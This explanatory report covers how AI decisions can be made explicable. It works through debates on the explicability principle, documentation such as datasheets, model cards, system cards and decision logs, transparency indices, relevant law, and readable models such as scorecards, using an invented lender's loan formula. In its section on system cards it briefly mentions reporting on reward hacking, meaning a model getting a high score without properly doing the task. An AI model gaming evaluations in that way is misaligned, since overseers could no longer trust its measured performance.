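# Ways to make AI systems explicable: documentation, counterfactual explanations and the analysis of neural networks

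## What it means for an AI system to be explicable

An AI system is explicable when people can say how it works and who is responsible for what it does. Organisations use AI to make or inform decisions about credit, jobs, parole and medical treatment, and often neither the people affected nor the system's builders can explain a particular result. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), treated this opacity as a current danger to rights. It heard of systems that profile prisoners in ways that harm ethnic minorities most, and of others that flag workers for discipline without good cause. The committee added that many people do not know that AI played a part in what happened to them.

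Two parties matter in every such case. The affected person is the person the decision is about, such as a loan applicant. The decision-maker is the organisation that uses the system and is accountable for the decision.

### Models, features and thresholds

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical rule that turns inputs into an output. A learning program finds the rule by searching past cases, the training data, for patterns, and an organisation then applies the rule to new cases. Each item of input is a feature. An invented lender, for example, might use a model with three features:

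score = 0.05 × income in £1,000s − 0.6 × missed payments − 0.03 × debt in £1,000s

The lender approves any application that scores 1.0 or more, a cut-off called the decision threshold. Someone at the lender chose this threshold and could move it to approve more or fewer people without changing the formula.

An applicant earns £30,000, has missed one payment and owes £10,000. Income adds 1.5 to the score, the missed payment subtracts 0.6 and the debt subtracts 0.3. The total is 0.6, so the lender refuses the loan. The average applicant earns £40,000, has missed 0.5 payments and owes £12,000, which gives a score of 2.0 − 0.3 − 0.36 = 1.34, well above what a loan requires.

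The three multipliers in the formula are its weights, and anyone who can do the sum can understand what they do. An extra £1,000 of income adds 0.05 whatever else the application contains. A neural network also has weights, but often millions or billions of them, spread over layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The result, called the unit's activation, passes to the next layer. The weights normally stay fixed once training ends, while the activations change with every input.

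When an AI system refuses an application, an engineer can print every weight and activation behind the decision and still be unable to tell the applicant why. Buijsman (2026) points out in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that there are too many calculations for anyone to survey, and that a single calculation in the middle of the network need not represent anything a person would recognise.

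### The principle and the dispute over it

Explicability owes much of its place in AI ethics to Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018), whose *AI4People* made recommendations for Europe. They worried about a "black box" mentality that treats decision systems, such as those used for parole and creditworthiness, as beyond human understanding and therefore beyond control. In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, Floridi and Cowls (2019) compared the 47 principles in six prominent statements of AI ethics and sorted them under four headings from medical ethics: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy (respect people's power to decide) and justice. The four headings did not cover everything, because all six documents also asked, under names such as "transparency" and "intelligibility", that people be able to understand AI decisions and hold someone to account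 for them.

Floridi and Cowls made explicability a fifth principle with two parts. Intelligibility concerns how the system works, and accountability concerns who is responsible for the way it works. A system can have one without the other. For example, a lender could publish its formula without naming anyone who will hear complaints, or a bank director could accept full responsibility for a network that no one at the bank understands.

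The fifth principle supports the other four. Nobody can tell whether a system does good or harm without some understanding of what it is doing, and people cannot sensibly choose what to delegate unless they know how the system would act in their place. Justice requires someone to hold accountable and an understanding of why things went wrong. The agreement among the six documents is narrower evidence than one might expect from 47 principles, since all six came from global initiatives or Western liberal democracies, as Floridi and Cowls acknowledge.

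Because explicability supports other principles, critics argue that it should not count as a separate one. Frank Ursin, Cristian Timmermann and Florian Steger, writing about radiology, argued that the four older principles of medical ethics already yield every duty that explicability would add. Doctors who must avoid harm have to be able to explain their reasoning, patients cannot give informed consent without adequate information, and fairness requires that they can appeal. João Cortese and colleagues argued that something that matters only for the sake of other principles is a condition for meeting them, not a principle itself. Defenders reply that the principles of medical ethics never had to be ultimate. On an older reading, they are mid-level principles that let people who disagree about moral theory still agree on what to do, and explicability can be one of them. The "mutuality principle"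 that Joseph DeMarco proposed in 2005 is a partial precedent, since it tells doctors to look for ways of serving all the other principles together before they conflict. *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics* (Cheon, 2025) treats explicability as a prima facie duty, one that binds unless a weightier duty overrides it.

Both camps think that people are owed an understandable account of important decisions. They disagree about whether this duty is independent or derives from other principles. The answer makes little difference to an applicant who has been refused, but in practice a derived duty does not apply where the principles behind it don't require an explanation.

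In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, the philosopher Scott Robbins (2019) argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. A parent demands a reason when a child hits her brother, but not when she starts to dance. Similarly, a loan refusal calls for reasons whether a clerk or a network produced it, while a move in the board game Go does not. People would also die if a rule that all AI must be explicable kept useful tools out of service. Robbins's example is software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest, with 93% accuracy against 73% for human operators, and some 30 seconds faster. Robbins regards it as harmless because a missed case leaves the caller no worse off than before, but also notes the worry that operators might stop listening for what the software does not flag.

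Suppose that an opaque lending model came with a perfect explanation of every refusal. Somebody would still have to check that the reasons were acceptable, as a high ratio of debt to income would be and skin colour would not. But a person who can do this already has a list of acceptable reasons and could write it into an ordinary program, which would make machine learning redundant. Without such a list, nobody could use the explanation to judge the decision.

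This objection is weaker than it looks, because people can recognise an acceptable reason more easily than they can judge how much it should count. A loan officer may be certain that income and missed payments matter and that height does not, but not know that one missed payment should count as much as £12,000 of income, as weights of 0.6 and 0.05 imply. Past repayment data can help to settle that. Robbins would allow people to learn such things from data and then hard-code them, which for three features would produce something much like the lender's formula, but not for thousands of interacting features. The argument therefore supports using simple models where decisions need reasons more strongly than it counts against asking for explanations.

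Others hold that accuracy is enough. The ethicist Alex London argues that medicine has long relied on treatments that worked before anyone knew why, so a reliable diagnostic system should not have to meet a higher standard. Buijsman replies that a person usually makes the final decision, so an accurate system does not guarantee accurate decisions. In one experiment that Buijsman reports, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% of the time with help from a system that was right in 86% of cases. When they disagreed with the system, they mostly kept their first answer. In another experiment, 181 professional recruiters did worse with a system that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate, apparently because the better system made them less careful. These results undercut the claim that accuracy is enough, but they do not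 show that explanations would fix the problem. Buijsman concedes that most experiments with current explanation methods find little or no improvement.

Buijsman still reaches a conclusion close to Robbins's, that people must be able to explain the final decision. A health insurer can use an opaque model to pay out claims that score high enough and send all the others to employees, who assess them without AI. An employee can then give reasons for every refusal. This arrangement requires one outcome that nobody needs to contest and enough staff to assess the remaining cases. A lender that adopted it would have to pay someone to reassess, without AI, the application from the person earning £30,000.

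Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, has since argued more strongly against post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. Such an explanation adds nothing of ethical value if the output can be checked, as when a doctor uses a biopsy to check a diagnosis of skin cancer. An explanation would matter a good deal for an output that nobody can check, such as the choice of the "best" job candidate, but then nobody can tell whether it matches what the model did. Robbins compares it to a translation from a language that no one can read, and concludes that people should avoid black-box models where they need reasons.

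Nobody can read the model, but anyone with access can run it to test an explanation of how it works. Mittelstadt's *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* describes using the explanation to predict what the model will do with inputs it has not yet processed, then checking those predictions against what it does. Poor predictions show that the explanation does not describe the model's real workings, although good predictions do not prove that it does.

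### Why people cannot see how a decision came about

An AI system can be opaque for several reasons, and addressing one may not help with another. In a 2016 article, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished opacity caused by secrecy, by lack of expertise and by the scale of the model.

A company may choose to hide how its system works to protect a trade secret, stop people gaming the system or avoid awkward questions. Old rule-based programs, as Robbins points out, are readable by their owners, so if the public cannot learn the rules, it is because the owners choose not to share them. The remedy is to disclose how the system works, if necessary only to an auditor who keeps the details confidential.

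A person who lacks expertise may not understand a system that is clear to someone else. The invented lender could print its formula on every refusal letter, and many applicants would still not understand it. Plain language, education, or an adviser who can read the formula for the applicant can remedy this.

Some AI systems are too large for even experts with full access to understand. If the lender replaced its formula with a large neural network, publishing the weights would satisfy a demand for openness but would not explain the network's decisions. A simpler model might help, as might research methods that find structure in the network's activations. In practice, a system can be opaque for several reasons at once. For example, a bank may license a large network from a supplier that keeps it secret. A court could order the supplier to disclose the network, but its size would still make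 it hard to understand.

### One decision or the whole system, and for whom

A request to explain a model may call for a global explanation, which covers how the model behaves in general, or a local one, which covers why it produced a particular output. The lender's formula is a global explanation of itself, since one person can hold all of it in mind. The statement that this applicant's missed payment took 0.6 off the score is a local explanation. According to Mittelstadt, a person can grasp a whole model at once only if it is fairly simple; a global explanation of a larger model can cover only parts of it, and a local explanation may identify one or two influential features without tracing every step.

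People affected by a decision mostly need a local explanation, one that covers their own case. They want to know what counted against them, whether it was accurate and legitimate, and what they might do next, and in some places the law entitles them to an answer. A complete causal account would make this information hard to find, but a short explanation can also be inadequate. Robbins observes that an applicant who learns that a loan was refused because of a high debt-to-income ratio still cannot judge whether the ratio was bad enough to justify the refusal, because that takes knowledge of lending.

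Robbins infers that explanations should go first to the users of a system, such as loan officers and doctors, who need to know enough to accept, challenge or overrule its output. A heat map that marks the suspicious region of a brain scan may help a radiologist but mean nothing to the patient. Cheon argues that both users and the people affected should get explanations, because they support the autonomy of those who decide and let those affected trust a decision with good reason. Cheon's view seems better, since an applicant whose file contains someone else's missed payment is far more likely to spot the error than the loan officer.

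Engineers need to find faults and will accept long, technical explanations that help them do it. Buijsman mentions that Tesla's driving software misclassified the full moon as an orange traffic light, which made cars slow down on the motorway. Explaining one such incident helps, but engineers also need to know what else the system might misclassify as a traffic light.

To check whether a system meets the rules wherever it is used, regulators need more than explanations of single decisions. They also need test results, records of what the system did, and documents such as model cards, which summarise a model's purpose, performance and limits. Some faults show up only across many decisions. Robbins describes a program that classifies moles and performs worse on dark skin. Skin colour is not among the reasons for its diagnoses, so an explanation of any one diagnosis could look sound, and regulators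 would have to compare error rates between groups to find the problem.

### Four tests for a remedy

Mittelstadt compiles many criteria for a good explanation, including sparsity and stability. For decisions about people, four tests matter most: whether the explanation is faithful, whether its audience can understand it, whether they can act on it, and whether an outsider can check it.

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the system actually computed. A letter that attributed the refusal to the applicant's short time at an address would be unfaithful, because the lender's model has no such feature. Failures are harder to spot when the explanation comes from a simplified copy of a complex model. The copy has to reproduce the original's mistakes as well as its correct answers, and Mittelstadt warns that it may hold only for a narrow range of cases, which the recipient can't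 know unless someone states it.

Making an explanation easier to understand means giving up some accuracy or covering fewer cases. A full list of a network's weights is completely faithful to the network, but no applicant could use it to understand a decision.

An explanation can be true and clear without helping a person act on it. Suppose the lender correctly told its applicant that debt had lowered the score, but paying off the entire £10,000 would raise the score from 0.6 to 0.9 and the lender would refuse again. Applicants also differ in what they want to do. Some want recourse, meaning steps that would get them a better decision next time. Others want contestability, meaning the ability to show that the decision was wrong and have it reversed, and advice on improving their finances does not help with that.

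Outside checking matters because the decision-maker usually picks the explanation and has an interest in how it sounds. The same decision may have several true explanations. In Mittelstadt's example, a law school's admissions model depends on ethnicity, entrance exam results and grades. The school could truthfully cite the grades alone, and a rejected candidate would have no reason to suspect discrimination. An auditor with the lender's formula and the applicant's data could recompute the score of 0.6 in a minute, but one with only the refusal letter would have to trust the lender.

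## Documenting the data, the model and the decisions

An auditor can check the lender's refusal only if the lender has recorded what it built and how it used it. Researchers and companies have proposed separate standard documents for the training data, the model, the service around it, the tests and the individual decisions. None of them requires anyone to understand the model's internal workings, so a developer can write them for a neural network as well as for a three-feature formula.

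### Datasheets for the training data

The lender's learning program derived its weights from records of past loans. If those records came mostly from one region, or from years when jobs were secure, the weights may work poorly for other applicants, and no one could tell this from the formula alone. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that the creators of a dataset write a datasheet for it, like the sheets of test results and recommended uses that manufacturers supply with electronic components.

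The questions in a datasheet follow the dataset's life cycle: why someone created it and who paid, what it contains, how the creators collected and cleaned the data, what others should use it for, and who maintains it. For data about people, the creators also state whether those people knew about the collection, consented to it and could later withdraw. Creators should read every question before they collect anything, while they can still change their plans. The main readers are developers choosing data for a model, although policy makers and the people in the data may also find the datasheet useful.

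A very important question for the lender would be whether the dataset is a sample and, if so, whether it represents the larger group. The lender finds out only whether the people it lends to repay, so the data can't show which of the applicants its staff refused would have been good borrowers. A datasheet can make the lender's developers aware of this gap, but can't fill it. Gebru and colleagues point out that a datasheet is also not proof of what a dataset contains.

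### A model card for the loan model

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that developers release each model with a one- or two-page card. The card has nine sections, and the main requirement is that developers report test results separately for different groups of people and for combinations of groups.

A 1976 court case shows why combinations of race and sex matter. Emma DeGraffenreid argued that General Motors discriminated against Black women. The judges disagreed, because the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories. But the secretaries were white and the Black factory workers were men, so Black women had no chance of either job.

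The lender's card might contain the following entries, with invented figures.

| Section | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model details | Loan score, version 2, from the lender's credit team, March 2026. A weighted sum of income, missed payments and debt. Send complaints to the head of credit. |
| Intended use | Personal loans of up to £15,000. Not for mortgages, business loans or setting interest rates. |
| Factors | Age and sex. The lender holds no data on ethnicity or disability, so it has not compared those groups. |
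| Metrics | Wrongful refusals: the share of good borrowers whom the model would refuse. Wrongful approvals: the share of defaulters whom it would approve. Decision threshold: 1.0. |
| Evaluation data | 5,000 loans that staff granted in 2023 without the model. 4,500 borrowers repaid and 500 defaulted. |
| Training data | 40,000 loans that staff granted between 2017 and 2022. |
| Quantitative analyses | Wrongful refusals: 12% overall, 12% for women, 12% for men, 20% for under-30s, 10% for older people, 24% for women under 30, 16% for men under 30. Wrongful approvals: 30% overall. |
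| Ethical considerations | A refusal may push people towards more expensive credit. |
| Caveats and recommendations | Nobody knows how applicants whom staff refused would have repaid. Test again every year. |

Among borrowers under 30, the model would wrongly refuse 108 of 450 women and 72 of 450 men. A comparison by sex alone would not show this difference, because slightly better results for older women offset it in the overall figure.

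Mitchell and colleagues found similar patterns when they filled in cards for two real models. A smile detector was far more likely to be wrong when it labelled an older man as smiling than when it gave anyone else that label. The first version of a program that scores comments for toxicity performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". A later version did much better, which is why each new version needs a new card. Because the errors also depend on the threshold, a digital card would ideally have a slider that lets readers change it and see the effect.

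The intended readers of a model card include developers, companies choosing a model, policy makers, and people affected by the model's decisions, who might use the card to seek a remedy.

### FactSheets, system cards and evaluation factsheets

A lender's service may contain more than one model, such as a program that reads payslips and passes the applicant's income to the scoring formula. Both might pass their own tests, but if the program records monthly pay as annual pay, the service will refuse people who should get loans. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) therefore proposed a document for the whole AI service. The supplier writes it, mainly for software developers at other companies who connect the service to their own products and may know little about machine learning. It covers intended use, accuracy, fairness, explainability, security and how the service handles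 data unlike its training data.

Arnold and colleagues at IBM borrowed the format from the declarations of conformity that suppliers issue in industries such as telecommunications. Suppliers usually run the tests for these declarations themselves and might choose conditions that favor their product. Arnold and colleagues wanted standards precise enough for customers to repeat the tests, which would avoid the cost of an independent laboratory.

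Developers of the most capable general-purpose models publish much longer documents, often called system cards, when they release a model. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compares the documents for five models released in 2025. OpenAI's document for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety tests, including attacks by several outside organisations and assessments of biological risk. Anthropic's document for Claude 4.5 went into the most detail about the model's behaviour, with sections on reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) and interpretability research. Meta gave more space to Llama 4's environmental footprint, and xAI gave more to the types of request Grok 4.1 refused. Because each company chooses its own topics, safety researchers, regulators and business customers struggle to compare the models. A bank that used one of these models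 to assess loan applications would still have to test it for that purpose.

Readers of a test result also need to know how the test was done. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) lists 27 questions for the creators of an evaluation to answer, covering who made it and when, what it measures, what data it uses, how it judges the answers, and how reliable and valid it is. Two tests of "reasoning" may measure different abilities, and a model trained on the test questions may score higher than it should. For the lender, the answers would show that the 12% rate of wrongful refusals comes only from people whom staff had already approved, so it may not hold for all applicants.

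### Logs of individual decisions

The decision-maker's software adds an entry to a decision log each time it produces a result. For the applicant earning £30,000, the entry would give the date, the model version, the three inputs and their sources, the score of 0.6, the threshold of 1.0, the refusal and the name of any employee who approved it. The likely readers are auditors, courts and staff who handle complaints, and the applicant might ask for a copy.

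Suppose the missed payment belonged to someone else. The log would show that the lender counted it and which credit agency supplied it. Without the missed payment, the score would have been 1.2 and the lender would have approved the loan. The model card could not reveal this error, because the model worked as the card describes.

The lender must also keep the version of the model it used, since it may later change the weights or the threshold. If the model were a neural network, an auditor could run the saved version on the logged inputs and confirm that it produced the refusal, but would still not know why. An auditor could also use many entries together to check, for example, whether refusals became more common after an update. To compare age groups, the lender would have to store applicants' ages, even though the formula does not use them.

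### How fully developers complete model cards

Model cards often omit what outsiders most need to know. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined the models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them, as of October 2022. Of 74,970 models, only 32,111 (42.8%) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. A keyword search found a section on training in 74.3% of the cards, but one on limitations in only 17.4% and one on evaluation in 15.4%. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had a section on limitations and 47% had one on evaluation. Developers who wrote an evaluation section tended to report overall results, which can hide the differences between groups that cards were supposed to expose.

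Liang and colleagues also tested whether adding cards increases downloads. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. Weekly downloads then rose moderately compared with those of 92 similar models. So a card may attract users with little effort from the developer, but downloads do not show whether those users chose a suitable model or avoided misusing it.

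Mamirov and colleagues examined 100 cards in 2025. More than 90% described the model's architecture, the computing power it needed and its performance metrics. About 65% mentioned safety tests and about 60% bias, often superficially. Only about 20% covered interpretability, the topic closest to the demand for an explanation. The large apparent rise in evaluation sections since 2022 may not reflect much improvement, because the two analyses used very different samples and ways of counting. The information is also hard to find, because the cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for instructions on how to use the model.

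### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Cards on a public website show what developers document, but not what large companies withhold. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies that build foundation models, the large models that others adapt for many tasks. Companies can earn up to 100 points for disclosures about the resources used to build their main model, the model itself, and its use and effects. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) reported in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025. Scores in 2025 ranged from 14 (xAI and Midjourney) to 95 (IBM).

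That fall partly reflects changes to the questions in 2025, not only a decline in openness. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new topics, raised the standard for several old ones and scored four companies for the first time, all of which did badly. Without those four, the 2025 average would be about 49. The share of companies that agreed to submit their own reports fell from 74% to 30%, and the researchers had to gather the information on six companies themselves.

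Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that the company released no technical report for Llama 4. Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments. Across the industry, companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models and how those models affect society.

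A company's rating depends heavily on the questions. Mamirov and colleagues gave xAI about 80%, compared with 14 out of 100 in the Index. They looked at newer documents and gave 45% of the weight to safety tests and critical risks, such as help with biological weapons, whereas many of the Index's questions are about data, labour, energy and use. They also used three language models to grade what a web search found. This let them assess 50 models for less than $3, but a vote among language models is weaker evidence than the Index's manual review.

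The latest edition of the Index, from December 2025, covers models that developers have since replaced, including Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and Grok 3, as listed in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) is more recent and assesses how 13 providers document the effects of their models after release. Its researchers reviewed more than 150 documents, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). They found uneven progress and warned that new laws and voluntary commitments increasingly lead companies to share information privately instead of publicly.

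### When others reuse a model

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download a model, train it further and pass it on. A lender might adapt one to read application forms, with only the model card as a source of information about it. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that cards are inadequate for such users. They analysed the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a card and 75.2% had some information on safety, but more popular models did not have fuller documentation, so demand from users does not seem to improve it.

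Many safety sections gave general warnings, such as that the model might produce harmful content, without describing any test or the conditions in which safeguards fail. Cards also rarely disclosed which other models were used in training. Developers often train a model on text that another model wrote, or use another model to judge its answers, and the new model may pick up the other's biases or habits of refusal. A lender that doesn't know about the other model cannot check for them.

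A third weakness is legal. Developers can ban certain uses in a separate policy, but only 21.2% of the models had one in their documentation. Many also came with permissive licences such as Apache 2.0, which grant broad rights without restrictions on use and may override the policy. Alibaba's usage policy for its Qwen models did not appear in their cards or licences.

Chae and colleagues propose three documents that support one another: a safety card that covers ancestry and tests under realistic misuse, a standard acceptable-use policy, and a licence that makes the policy binding. They accept that developers have an incentive to disclose selectively, but think this would be harder if all three documents had to agree. That seems optimistic when one developer writes all three, though a binding licence would at least give the policy some force. Their evidence on safety also comes partly from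 counting keywords, which shows whether a card mentions a risk but not how well the card deals with it.

### What the law requires developers to document

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on those models. Providers can meet this duty by following a code of practice, which includes a form that resembles a model card. According to Chae and colleagues, the form covers the origin and characteristics of the training data, copyright, the model's abilities and limits, and its intended and restricted uses.

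The duty to inform companies that build on a model generally does not apply to models under a free and open-source licence. Models that pose a "systemic risk" are not exempt, and the Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Of the 500 models that Chae and colleagues examined, 61.4% had permissive open-source licences, so the documentation of many popular models may depend on voluntary model cards.

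California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers must publish a report on each new frontier model, stating its intended uses and restrictions, and the largest developers must also summarize how they assessed catastrophic risks. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks. Both laws are mainly meant to prevent disasters, and neither would cover the lender's small formula.

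The EU's rules for high-risk systems are closer to the lender's case, since they cover AI that assesses people's creditworthiness. An annex to the Act lists the technical documentation that providers must keep for the authorities, including the system's purpose, design, data and test results. High-risk systems must also be able to log events automatically. The duty to explain a decision to the person affected is separate from these record-keeping duties.

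### Cards written by language models

Writing this documentation takes time, so researchers have tried using language models to do it. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, built one tool that rearranges existing cards into a standard format and another that writes new cards from a model's files and research paper. The first tool could reduce the confusion over section names. In tests on 48 cards, it typically lost 4.5% of the information and misplaced material in 1.9% of sections.

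The second tool, which had a harder task, produced 26 entirely correct cards out of 48, and the others typically had one inaccurate section. Most of the errors were speculation or citations that did not support the text. The tool matched human writers less closely on caveats and recommendations, which require judgement. Toma and colleagues selected popular models with long, detailed cards, so the tool might do worse on poorly documented models, where it would be most useful.

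In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 2,541 cases and found a trade-off between completeness and faithfulness to the sources. They also had three models draft each card, and the drafts agreed closely on ethical considerations, mostly because the sources contained little about them. Someone who knows how a company means to use a model can fill such a gap, but software with only the research paper can do little more than guess or leave it blank.

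Gebru and colleagues opposed automatic datasheets for a different reason. They wanted the questions to make people think about what they were collecting, and perhaps change their plans, which won't happen if software supplies the answers afterwards. This objection is weaker for measurements. In Liang and colleagues' sample, automatic tools produced 84.8% of the sections on environmental impact, and few developers reported anything on the subject without them.

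### Who can vouch for a model

A model card can justify using a model without explaining any of its decisions. If the lender's staff wrongly refused 18% of good borrowers and the model wrongly refused 12%, the lender would have a reason to use the model. A 27-year-old woman whom the model refused could see from the card that it makes more mistakes with women of her age. She could object to the model for that reason, but she would not know why it had refused her or whether the decision was a mistake.

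She would also be relying on the lender's own figures. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a card's accuracy depends on its authors' honesty, and doubt that any standard format could soon prevent misleading cards. There is some evidence for this concern. Chae and colleagues cite research that found a significant gap between the performance developers claimed for their models and the performance other people measured when using them.

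One reply is that the public does not have to read or believe these documents, because experts can check a model for them. Most people trust a car's brakes without knowing how they work. Arnold and colleagues describe similar checks in other industries. Approved laboratories must test children's products in the United States, and independent agencies rate corporate bonds. On this view, an applicant does not need to understand the model but does need good reason to trust the inspectors.

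This is a good reply to the complaint that model cards are too technical for the public, provided that the experts are independent and can see what they need to. Bond ratings are a warning, since issuers pay the rating agencies, which gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that collapsed in 2008. Experts' access to AI systems is also limited. Wan and colleagues found that only some companies let outsiders test a model before release, and Stanford HAI reports that only IBM, of the 13 companies, gave outsiders such as auditors access to its training data. Confidential disclosure could let inspectors see more, but the public would still need to know who the inspectors were, what they had checked and what they had concluded.

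Even a thorough inspection covers the model, not each applicant's file. Experts could correctly certify the lender's formula, and it could still refuse an applicant a loan because their file wrongly included someone else's missed payment. To discover the error, the applicant needs the log entry or an explanation of the decision.

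## Using models simple enough to read

A refused applicant needs no separate explanation if the lender's model is simple enough to work through by hand. Researchers call such models inherently interpretable, because the calculation that produces the output also explains it. The lender's formula is almost this simple, and whole numbers would make it easier to use.

### Four kinds of readable model

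In the lender's formula, £6,000 of income adds 0.3 to the score, £10,000 of debt subtracts 0.3 and a missed payment subtracts 0.6. Counting 0.3 as one point turns the formula into a scorecard:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Each full £6,000 of income | +1 |
| Each missed payment | −2 |
| Each full £10,000 of debt | −1 |
| **Needed for approval** | **4** |

The applicant who earns £30,000, has missed one payment and owes £10,000 gets 5 − 2 − 1 = 2 points. The lender can print this sum on the refusal letter. If the missed payment was someone else's, the applicant could see that the error took off 2 points and that the correct score of 4 would have been enough.

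Rounding changes some decisions. Someone who earns £23,000 and has no debts or missed payments scores 1.15 under the formula, which is enough for a loan, but gets 3 points on the card, which is not. Liu, Zhong and colleagues warn in *FasterRisk* (2022) that rounding an existing model's weights does not reliably produce a good scorecard. Newer programs search for whole-number points directly. One, RiskSLIM, from *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016), minimises prediction errors plus a penalty for each item on the card, which keeps the card short.

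Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) shows a five-line RiskSLIM scorecard that estimates how likely someone leaving prison is to be arrested within three years. A score of 2 means a risk of 73.1%, and −1 means 11.9%.

A rule list is a series of if-then rules in which the first rule that fits determines the output. Rudin gives one that predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. A program called CORELS found these rules by minimising the error rate plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, it would add a rule only if the rule cut the error rate by at least one percentage point.

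A decision tree is a set of branching questions. The first question in the lender's tree might be whether the applicant has missed a payment. Applicants who haven't would need an income of £25,000, and those who have would need £40,000. A missed payment always subtracts 2 points on the scorecard, but in a tree the effect of one feature can depend on another.

A generalised additive model has one curve per feature and adds up their values:

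score = f₁(income) + f₂(missed payments) + f₃(debt)

In an additive model, a learning program fits a curve for each feature to past data. To get a score, a person reads one number off each curve and adds them up. If the applicant's numbers were 1.7, −0.8 and −0.2, the total would be 0.7 and the lender would refuse. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) points out that linear models and scorecards are special cases of additive models. In the lender's formula, all three curves are straight lines, so an extra £10,000 adds as much to the score at an income of £200,000 as at £20,000, whereas a curve could level off as income rises. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a popular additive model, can also include terms for pairs of features, which a person can read from a grid.

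### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that organisations should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones after the fact. Her reasons are that post-hoc explanations always misrepresent the model in some cases, and that readable models are often just as accurate when the data form a table of meaningful features.

The case for the first premise is that an explanation that matched an opaque model for every input would be equivalent to the model. If people could read it, they would not need the original. A readable explanation of an unreadable model must therefore be wrong for some inputs, and the recipient can't tell whether their own input is one of them. An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs but give the wrong reasons. COMPAS is a commercial program that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica approximated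 it with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS was biased. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, only features correlated with it, such as age and criminal history.

This premise is most convincing for explanations that try to cover a whole model. A statement about one case can leave a lot out and still be faithful to the model. For example, anyone who can run an opaque loan model can check whether £5,000 less debt would have changed the result.

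Common explanation methods can be wrong, though. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, trained an EBM to identify people who had had a heart attack from their answers to a US health survey. They could calculate exactly how much each feature mattered to the EBM overall, so they used this to check two popular post-hoc methods, LIME and SHAP. LIME's top ten features included only about six of the true top ten, while SHAP came closer.

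Rudin expects accurate, readable models to exist because limited data rarely identify one best model. Many models may predict about equally well, even if they disagree about particular people, and the larger this set is, the more likely it is to include a simple one. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest, for example, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but an additive model that needed no separate explanation predicted default just as well and won a prize.

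Opaque models also have drawbacks that matter more when the stakes are high. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If staff mistype 1% of them, and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake. The rule list needs only age, sex and number of offences, so about 3% of forms would contain a mistake. The rule list was also about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. Judges also have to combine a risk score with other facts. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

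Rudin suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate readable ones were. *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2019), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO) and The Alan Turing Institute, is milder and tells organisations to match a model's interpretability to its use and its impact on people.

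A readable model also has to be public, or at least open to the people it affects. Rudin thinks COMPAS might be readable if its owner published it. But companies that charge for predictions have little reason to publish their models, and a list of three rules would be hard to sell.

### How much accuracy a readable model costs

Whether readable models are accurate enough depends on the data and on the models they are compared with. Credit researchers usually measure accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repays. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. According to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods found that ensembles, which combine many models, raised AUC by 0.03 to 0.05.

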